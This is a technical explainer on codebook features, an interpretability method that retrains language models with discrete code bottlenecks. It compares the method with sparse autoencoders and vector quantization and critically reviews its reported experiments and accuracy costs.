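# Codebook features: a method for making neural networks interpretable, and what became of it

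## Background: why researchers look for sparse features inside neural networks

Codebook features are a method for making language models easier to interpret by retraining them. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a bottleneck to every layer of already trained models, then continued training until the models worked with the bottlenecks in place. Each bottleneck passes on only the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list. Each code is either on or off at a given point in the text, so a researcher can record exactly which codes were on and try to work out what each one represents. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It appeared in October 2023, within weeks of two papers on the sparse autoencoder, another tool for the same purpose,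 which leaves the studied model unchanged and later became the standard choice.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each token, which one comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which its layers then revise one after another. The vector that a layer produces for one token is called an activation.

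The layers do not overwrite each other's results. Each one computes something from the vector as it stands and adds the outcome back in, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reaches the others through it. A standard layer has two parts, so with $h$ for the residual stream the update runs

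$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens that matter for the current one and adds information from their residual streams to the current token's. For instance, to continue a sentence after "she", a model needs what it has already computed about the woman named ten words earlier.

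The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. They are the obvious place to start interpreting a network because the nonlinear function acts on each of them individually. The residual stream has no such natural units, since rotating all its axes and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many neurons also share its dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a hundred times more neurons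 have written to the stream than it has dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a network by labeling its neurons one at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals little about the input.

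The best-known explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this is a month". The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features.

A small example shows how this can work at all. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: red, green and blue. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give each colour its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

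$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Neither neuron stands for a colour any more. The first, for example, has the value −1/2 for both green and blue. But the dot product of the activation with the red direction still measures how much red is present. It is 1 for pure red and −1/2 for pure green. The −1/2 is a false reading caused only by the overlap between directions (interference), and a ReLU sets it to zero. As long as only one colour is on at a time, two numbers are enough to recover all three features.

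This encoding breaks down for mixtures. A dark red, with red at one third and green and blue at zero, lands on the point (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds each. White lands on the same point as black. The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can be on at once. Sparsity matters so much in what follows because features can share neurons with little ambiguity only if few of them are active at the same time.

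In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room for extra features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

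Researchers are less certain how much of this applies to large language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. This affects the choice of remedy.

### Change the model, or decompose it afterwards

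In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition. The first is to build models that don't have it. The second is to take an ordinary model and, after training, find the directions that its features occupy. This is a form of dictionary learning, which searches for a list of vectors such that every data point is approximately a sum of a few of them. The third is a hybrid, which changes the model just enough to make the later decomposition easier.

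*Toy Models of Superposition* describes drawbacks both to training a model without superposition and to decomposing a finished model into features. A penalty on the hidden activations easily removed superposition in the toy networks, but it raised the loss. The researchers expected a real language model to lose a lot of performance, because much of what it knows is rare. For example, models had some knowledge of several of the researchers, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Decomposing a finished model does it no damage, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the computation is enormous.

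A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had explored all three options. They described the first as creating models without superposition, "perhaps by encouraging activation sparsity", and had given up on it. They had been willing to accept worse performance for a readable model, but the neurons were still polysemantic even when they trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time, which rules out superposition altogether.

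Bricken and colleagues used a small example to explain why a neuron may respond to more than one feature. A model has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and each example in its dataset contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts correctly in that quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models, which are also trained on cross-entropy loss, will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few cleanly, and that changing the architecture will not make them fully readable.

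This objection applies to codebook features because they change the model and cross-entropy is the main part of their training loss. How much it matters depends on whether units are scarce. If the same model has four on-off units, one per feature, the loss falls to zero and the model gains nothing by using one unit for several features. In the work of Tamkin and colleagues, a codebook, the full list of codes available at one place in the network, usually has 10,000 entries, far more than the activation has dimensions. Only experiments can show whether that is enough for the features of English, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that one code may end up carrying several features.

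In the toy-model paper's terms, the method looks most like a hybrid, because it retrains the network but also produces a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions, as dictionary learning does. The codes may overlap as much as the three colours do. Unlike in dictionary learning, nobody has to infer afterwards which codes were on, because the network itself has to select them. Barez and colleagues use the term interpretability-by-design for methods that build readability into the model, as opposed to post-hoc methods, which analyse a model as it is.

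### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues looked for features in the activations of a model that had already been trained. They deliberately chose a weak dictionary-learning method because they found that standard methods overfitted, and they worried that a very powerful one might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

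$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The vector $f$ has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than $x$. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths and so drives most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's weight. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that really are present. A later variant avoids this by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, under which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero. In both versions the remaining features have graded strengths, whereas a code in a codebook is either on or off.

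Within weeks of each other, two groups established sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a tool for finding interpretable features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions from other methods, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024; first circulated in September 2023 and usually cited under Cunningham's name). On one grammatical task, identifying who receives something in a sentence, they could also trace the model's behaviour to a finer set of causes than earlier decompositions allowed. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, examined one set of 4,096 features closely, and argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that several matched no single neuron. Both groups used small models; researchers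 extended the method to large ones in 2024.

### Vector quantization

The other ancestor of codebook features comes from data compression. To quantize a vector is to replace it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that one need only store the entry's number. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into a neural network, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). An encoder turns an input such as an image into vectors $z_e(x)$. The network swaps each of them for its nearest neighbour among the learned entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$,

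$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \operatorname{argmin}_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2,$$

and a decoder rebuilds the input from the replacements alone. In one experiment the encoder reduced an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 choices from a list of 512 entries, roughly a fortyfold saving in bits, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurred.

The list is learned along with the rest of the network. During training, each entry moves towards the encoder outputs it has replaced, so it comes to represent a cluster of similar vectors. Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the nearest entry, so van den Oord and colleagues copied them from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the swap had not happened. They describe vector quantization as one of the simplest dictionary-learning algorithms, which makes it more similar to the SAE than its origins suggest.

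A VQ-VAE uses a codebook, a list of learned vectors, to compress images or sound. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks between the layers of a working language model and allowed several entries to be active at once instead of one.

### The paper and its authors

Tamkin did the work at Stanford University. Goodman was his doctoral adviser there, according to the profile page *Alex Tamkin* from the AI safety organisation FAR AI. Tamkin was the main researcher, Taufeeque, at FAR AI, was the main engineer, and Goodman gave feedback and advice. By the time the preprint came out in October 2023, Tamkin had moved to the AI company Anthropic. He also co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on 4 October that year.

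The preprint cites both sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers as concurrent work, which explains why its experiments compare codes with single neurons but not with SAEs. An appendix argues how codes and SAEs compare, without measurements. The final version, *Codebook Features* (2024), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its abstract adds one result to the preprint's, that switching codes on could change the gender of the pronouns a model produced as well as the topic it wrote about.

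## How a codebook layer works and how it is trained

### One pass through the layer

Each of the $C$ codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$ in a codebook has as many numbers as the activation $a$. The layer first measures how closely $a$ points in the direction of each code, using the cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It then takes the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and adds them up. With $S$ for the set of their indices, the output is

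$$\mathcal{C}(a) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i ,$$

and the rest of the network receives this sum in place of $a$.

Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the codebook holds the four codes (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and $k = 2$. The similarities are about 0.95, 0.82, 0.32 and −0.95. The layer therefore switches on the first two codes and outputs (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).

The activation (6, 2) is twice as long as (3, 1) but points the same way, so all four similarities are the same and the output is again (1.6, 0.8). The output therefore loses the activation's strength. A sparse autoencoder with the same directions could keep it by writing (3, 1) as 2.25 times the first direction plus 1.25 times the second, and doubling both weights for (6, 2). The codebook also discards moderate differences in direction, so (3, −1) and (5, 4) both come out as (1.6, 0.8).

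The example leaves out layer normalisation, which Tamkin and colleagues apply to each activation before the comparison. This recentres the activation's numbers and rescales them to a standard spread. They found that it improved accuracy and made training more stable.

### Where the codebooks sit

In the attention part of a layer, every head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream. In the MLP part, a single codebook acts on the block's output just before the addition. For a model with codebooks in both places, with $z_j$ for the output of head $j$ and $W_O$ for the projection, the update from the previous section becomes

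$$h' = h + W_O\,[\mathcal{C}_1(z_1), \dots, \mathcal{C}_H(z_H)], \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathcal{C}(\mathrm{MLP}(h')).$$

Tamkin and colleagues did not apply a codebook to the residual stream $h$ itself, because deep networks are much easier to train when they have an uninterrupted path from the first layer to the last.

If the attention heads and MLP block in every layer have codebooks, the residual stream contains only the token's initial embedding and what the codes have added, so a list of active codes is a complete record of those additions. But each codebook model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text has codebooks on only one of the two. In the attention version, the MLP blocks still add unrestricted continuous vectors to the stream, which the list leaves out.

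This leakage matters most when the goal is to remove information. In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) tried to make a model forget a topic by deleting the codes associated with it, which won't work if the same information can bypass the codebook. They put a single codebook after the residual connection, so that everything had to pass through it. This made the bottleneck tighter, and performance fell significantly with only one code active at a time, so they had to allow several.

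### How much information gets through

Four codes with $k = 2$ allow at most six different outputs, one for each pair, and three bits are enough to tell six things apart. In general, a codebook can transmit at most

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil \text{ bits}$$

per token. With 10,000 codes, this comes to 14 bits for $k = 1$, 91 bits for $k = 8$ and 804 bits for $k = 100$. An ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits, and even a version rounded to 4 bits per number takes up 4,096.

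In a summary published by FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues say the reduction is by a factor of more than 100. That is right for one codebook with $k = 8$ compared with a full 1,024-number activation. It is too high for their 24-layer attention model, where each layer has 16 heads with a codebook each. The 16 codebooks in a layer can together transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about an eleventh of the original. This is still a severe restriction, and it was not obvious that a language model could work under it.

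### Training

Finetuning changes the model's own weights as well as the codes, and it is cheaper than training a codebook model from scratch. The Wikipedia model took 20,000 training steps, and most runs needed between one and four A100 GPUs. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(a),\, \mathrm{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

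The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token $x_i$ that comes next. The second is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and output. The layer selects codes by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so codes tended to grow and make training unstable. The reconstruction loss is there to prevent this.

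The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat $a$ as a constant when working out how to reduce the loss. The reconstruction loss can therefore move the codes towards the activation without moving the activation itself. In the example, the output (1.6, 0.8) misses the activation (3, 1) by (1.4, 0.2). A plain gradient step of size 0.1 adds (0.14, 0.02) to both active codes, and their sum moves to (1.88, 0.84). Since activations of many lengths and directions share a code, training moves it to a compromise among them. The VQ-VAE of van den Oord and colleagues has an additional term that moves the encoder's outputs towards the list entries. Tamkin and colleagues found it important to prevent this kind of movement, which would have damaged the language model's abilities.

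The gradient of the language-modelling loss also has to reach the weights before the codebook, but the hard selection blocks it. A tiny change in $a$ usually leaves the same $k$ codes on, so the true gradient is zero. Copying the gradient past the selection, as in the VQ-VAE, avoids this problem. This technique is called the straight-through estimator, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The resulting estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes through several layers. Tamkin and colleagues still used it to train networks with a codebook in each of 24 layers.

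Only the codes selected for a token receive a gradient from it, so a code that the layer never selects does not change, and many codes end up unused. Even so, in experiments on artificial data, starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy than starting with too many.

Raising $k$ brought diminishing returns in MLP blocks, so Tamkin and colleagues split the block's output into 16 equal chunks and gave each chunk its own codebook, an arrangement they call grouped codebooks. The layer quantizes the chunks separately and joins the results. This is an old data compression technique called product quantization, and it lets much more information through the layer. With 10,000 codes per chunk and $k = 64$, the 16 codebooks could together transmit about 8,900 bits, more than half of the 16,384 in the original activation.

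Part of the grouped model's improvement came from giving its codes a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the network. No other model did this, and it alone raised accuracy by 4 to 5%. Grouping may also make the codes harder to interpret. The MLP block's output has no natural axes, so there is no reason for a feature to fall within one chunk, and a researcher may have to piece it together from several codebooks. Wu and colleagues similarly object that separate codebooks for attention heads make it difficult to track which ones contributed to a given pattern.

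### Why the whole network has to be retrained

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that finetuning leaves the researcher interpreting a new network instead of the original one. It would be better to freeze the model and train only the codebooks. They tried this, and also tried training from random weights, on attention models for three datasets. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, TinyStories of machine-written children's stories, and TokFSM of number sequences produced by an artificial system with 100 states. The table gives the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the first two datasets and, for TokFSM, the percentage of steps in the model's generated sequences that the system's rules allow.

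| Dataset and model | Everything trained, pretrained start | Everything trained, random start | Model frozen, codebooks trained on language-modelling loss | Model frozen, codebooks trained on reconstruction loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | 46.16 | 38.53 | 31.22 | 28.35 |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | 57.91 | 55.67 | 47.08 | 51.73 |
| TokFSM, 4 layers | 96.39 | 52.35 | 58.48 | 43.44 |

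Freezing the model lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on WikiText-103, about twice the drop from discarding the pretrained weights. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the network adapting to the codebooks, not just from the codebooks uncovering discrete structure that was already there. Accuracy drops less in the one-layer model, which would make sense if errors build up from one codebook to the next, although the models also differ in other ways.

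Tamkin and colleagues caution that they did not tune the settings exhaustively for each variant, and the TinyStories results suggest that this matters. Codebooks trained only to reconstruct activations beat codebooks trained directly to predict the next token, which is hard to explain if both runs were near their best possible performance. The paper's main results also give a slightly different figure for the WikiText-103 model, 46.68% instead of 46.16%. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap of 15 points.

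### Points or directions

Codebooks and sparse autoencoders define a feature differently. Tamkin and colleagues call the usual view features-as-directions, in which a feature is a direction in the space of activations and the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. In a codebook, a feature is a point, a fixed vector that the layer either adds or leaves out. Tamkin and colleagues give three arguments for treating features as points.

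A single direction can hold several features. Suppose a later layer takes the activation strength $x$ along a direction, computes $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$, and acts on whichever is largest. The first is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 2, and the third when it is above 2. Weak, medium and strong activation along that direction therefore act as three different signals. A code cannot do this because it carries only one bit.

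Strengths are also ambiguous. A strength of 0.52 may mean that the property is probably present, or that it is definitely present but only to a moderate degree. It's also unclear where a researcher should draw the line between present and absent.

The last argument is that weak activations can hide information. It goes back to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which changed the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks so that large values suppress small ones. The new function leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. On its own, the change made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation afterwards removed this penalty, and people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%. But normalisation scales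 small vectors back up, and Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that some features were still in superposition, carried by activations too small for anyone to notice. In a codebook, a code that is off contributes exactly zero, so it can't carry information this way. A top-k sparse autoencoder also sets most of its features to exactly zero, but the precise strengths of the others can still hide information.

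Tamkin and colleagues raise three objections to their own view. One is that many properties come in degrees, such as how positive a sentence is, and an on-off code cannot express a degree. They share this concern, but reply that the network could use different codes for different levels, or switch on more codes for a stronger feature, and that codebook models predict text well despite the restriction. Another objection, which they concede, is that one code may stand for several features. A larger codebook might help, as might letting $k$ vary from token to token, but they are not sure either would solve the problem, and a direction can also stand for several features.

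The remaining objection is that a feature may correspond to a combination of codes. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. *Codebook Features* argues that selection by cosine similarity is too simple for the network to choose elaborate combinations. This seems too optimistic, at least for pairs. In a high-dimensional space most codes are nearly perpendicular, so with $k = 2$ an activation pointing halfway between two codes will usually select exactly those two, and finetuning can teach the earlier layers to produce such an activation. The reply about degrees also makes this objection harder to dismiss, because a property with five levels then needs five codes, so features and codes no longer match one to one.

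### On-off features in frozen models

An informal experiment posted on a forum tested how well a list of points describes the activations of an ordinary small language model, Pythia-70M. It used k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster and is close to a codebook with $k = 1$. With several thousand clusters or more, the centres accounted for 72 to 87% of the variance in the activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones, which often exceed 90%. The experimenter did not think this counted for or against sparse autoencoders. The result also doesn't distinguish between points and directions, since a long enough list of points can approximate many kinds of data.

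Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested the argument about weak activations more directly. One feature they had found in a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, responded to documentation inside Python code when strongly active, but at its weakest it also responded to many kinds of text unrelated to programming. They trained top-k sparse coders on frozen models and added a step that set the strength of every feature that remained active to 1. Most of these coders were skip-transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict an MLP block's output from its input. They scored each feature by having a language model write an explanation of it from examples, then having a language model use that explanation to judge where the feature would be active.

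Averaged over features, the on-off coders scored at least as well as the continuous ones in every layer and at every value of $k$. However, they reconstructed activations less accurately, and replacing the original activations with their output raised the language model's loss by more. They also produced some features that fired extremely often and that nobody could interpret. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, the continuous coders scored slightly higher. The researchers hypothesize that these very frequent features carry the information that weak activations held in the continuous coders. They suspect that some polysemanticity cannot be removed, and they do not recommend on-off coders for most purposes.

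Their results don't all support that verdict. On a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, the on-off coder stayed ahead even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on one measure and 0.70 to 0.67 on the other. Those figures come from a single training run, whereas the small model's results are averaged over three. The scores can also be too high. A feature for words about searching got a perfect score even though it failed to fire on some occurrences of "search".

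On-off coding may not always produce very frequent features. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on-off autoencoders on frozen Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They added a penalty, computed over batches of examples, for features that are on too often or tend to be on together. This suppressed the very frequent features, and in four of five settings their method found more active features than any alternative. But its average interpretability score was below that of a top-k sparse autoencoder in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. The scores would be much the same if the unreadable information had spread from a few frequent features to many rarer ones.

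Cho and colleagues also expect on-off coding to split a graded property into several features. When they let groups of four on-off units in one layer each represent a single graded value, the reconstruction error fell by 40% and the number of active features dropped from 5,464 to 2,841. We would expect such a drop in features if many of them had been pieces of the same graded property.

Unlike the weights of these frozen models, a codebook model's weights can change until the information fits the codes. How far this prevents the problem that Quirke and colleagues found is unknown. In the one-layer TinyStories model, a few codes were active extremely often and many others hardly at all, a pattern that Tamkin and colleagues compare to the frequencies of words in a language. They did not score the codes by frequency, so the most frequent ones could either represent common, readable features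 or hold the unreadable information.

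## What the experiments showed and what the method cost

### An artificial task with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a model of English should represent, so it is hard to check whether a codebook has found them. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with TokFSM, a dataset of number sequences whose features they knew in advance. The sequences come from a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states. This one has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, it moves to one of 10 randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The model receives the digits one at a time, so the states 18, 00, 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, the model has to combine digits into states, know which states can come next, and turn its prediction back into digits.

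The network was a small transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and activations of 128 numbers. Tamkin and colleagues trained it with codebooks on only the attention heads, and also with codebooks on both the heads and the MLP blocks.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next digit correct (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36 | 96.77 |
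| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Accuracy on the next digit barely differs between the models because the machine moves at random, so even a perfect model can't predict which successor comes next. For the same reason, with ten equally likely successors, the average loss can't fall below $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ per transition, or about 1.15 for each of the two digits. The share of valid transitions is a more informative measure, since random digits would produce a valid transition only about 10% of the time.

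Adding codebooks only to the attention heads barely increases the rate of forbidden moves. But the model that Tamkin and colleagues analysed, which has $k = 1$ and codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP layers, makes a forbidden move in more than a third of its steps, compared with about one in thirty for the original model.

The codes in this model are easy to study because only one code per codebook is active at a time. In the first MLP block, only 11 codes were ever active. They respond to individual digits because this network runs attention and MLP in parallel, which leaves the first MLP block without access to earlier digits. The three later blocks have two other kinds of codes. State codes switch on at the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in 40. State-plus-digit codes switch on one digit later, in response to a particular state followed by the first digit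 of the next. There are 686 such combinations of state and digit, because the ten successors of a state start with about seven different digits on average.

To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues treated each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it detects. For each code, they found the neuron with the highest precision when its threshold was set to match the code's recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

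Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons per MLP layer and conclude that the codebooks separate features that the neurons represent in superposition. This argument depends on the 686 state-plus-digit combinations, which outnumber the neurons even if each block has 512, as the usual design would imply. The 100 states alone would not show superposition, since 128 neurons could represent them one each.

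In the early layers, nearly every code responds to a single state or combination, but in later layers many respond to several. Some sharing was unavoidable in the last MLP block, where only 247 codes were active. Inputs that share a code tend to lead to similar predictions, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the later layers are already preparing to predict the next digit instead of identifying the state. They wrote in a Stanford AI Lab blog post that the model gives almost every state a separate code, which fits the earlier layers better than the later ones.

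Most of the codes went unused. Individual attention heads used between 40 and 3,071 of their 10,000 codes. Across all 20 codebooks, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes (7%) were active at least once on the test sequences.

A code can reliably detect a state without affecting the network's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the codes had an effect by replacing the active code with one for a different state. Over 500 random transitions, they measured how far the resulting prediction was from the correct one for the new state. Replacing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to this target, and replacing state-plus-digit codes made it almost identical. Replacing codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the network uses these codes and that several MLP layers jointly store the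 state.

This evidence comes from a network that does the task badly, though. The share of valid transitions recovers to 95.82% only at $k = 128$, when there are as many active codes as dimensions in the MLP output and four times as many as in a single head's output. By the capacity formula, a head's codebook could then transmit about 1,100 bits, more than the 512 bits in the head's output (32 numbers at 16 bits each), so it is hardly a bottleneck. Tamkin and colleagues did not repeat the precision test on the models with higher $k$, so we don't know whether a network can have one clean code per state and also follow the rules, even for this simple machine.

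### Accuracy on real text

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues finetuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The last two columns below compare each model with the same network finetuned without codebooks.

| Dataset | Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Relative change (%) |
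|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Pretrained only | 1.82 | 56.22 | −3.05 | −5.1 |
| TinyStories | Finetuned, no codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27 | – | – |
| TinyStories | Attention, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91 | −1.36 | −2.3 |
| TinyStories | MLP, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47 | +0.20 | +0.3 |
| WikiText-103 | Finetuned, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52 | – | – |
| WikiText-103 | Finetuned 160M model, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75 | −3.77 | −7.5 |
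| WikiText-103 | Attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68 | −3.84 | −7.6 |
| WikiText-103 | Attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44 | −2.08 | −4.1 |
| WikiText-103 | MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47 | −8.05 | −15.9 |
| WikiText-103 | MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46 | −2.06 | −4.1 |

Both TinyStories codebook models beat the pretrained model, but this is due to the extra training, since finetuning without codebooks helps about as much or more. Compared with the finetuned model, the model with MLP codebooks does no worse, and the one with attention codebooks scores a little over one percentage point lower.

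The larger model lost more accuracy. The version that Tamkin and colleagues analysed, with attention codebooks and $k = 8$, lost 3.84 points and ended up level with an ordinary model of 160 million parameters, less than half the original's size. Its loss rose by 0.33, so the probability it gives to the correct next token is typically about 28% lower. The codebooks also made the model considerably larger. It has 384 of them, one for each of the 16 heads in each of 24 layers, and their 3.84 million codes of 64 numbers each add about 246 million parameters.

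In the summary published by FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy more favourably, writing that accuracy is "usually reduced by less than 5%". This is true of five of the six codebook models in the table if the figure means percentage points. If it means a relative change, it is true of four, and the exceptions are the Wikipedia model they analysed and the one with ungrouped MLP codebooks. The two Wikipedia models that stay under 5% in relative terms both have $k = 64$, so their bottlenecks compress far less than the hundredfold that the same summary describes.

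The Stanford AI Lab post reports "little drop in accuracy" for codebooks placed after both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. No language model in the paper's results table has codebooks in both places. Only the TokFSM results cover that combination, and they show a large drop in accuracy at low $k$.

The language models still work surprisingly well under the restriction. Without steering, they produce mostly grammatical text with unreliable facts, as the base models do. Tamkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation inside transformers is already sparse along understandable features or can be made so. Accuracy fell much further in their experiments with frozen models, which favours the second possibility.

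### What the codes respond to

To find out what a code represents, a researcher collects passages where the code was active and looks for what they have in common. In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months following a preposition, years in the 2000s, names beginning with B, units of area, and evaluative words such as "excellent". In the TinyStories model, they found codes for fire, fighting, negative emotions, and dialogue addressed to "you".

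A code is sometimes on at an unexpected word. The fighting code, for example, was on at "the" in a sentence about children fighting over a thread. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. A list of the words at which a code was on can therefore be misleading, so anyone labelling codes has to read the surrounding text.

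English has no list of true states to check codes against, so Tamkin and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. They picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings, such as "years beginning with 2", and wrote a pattern for each. They then measured how precisely each code detected matches and compared it with the most precise neuron at the same recall. On average, the codes' precision was more than 30% higher.

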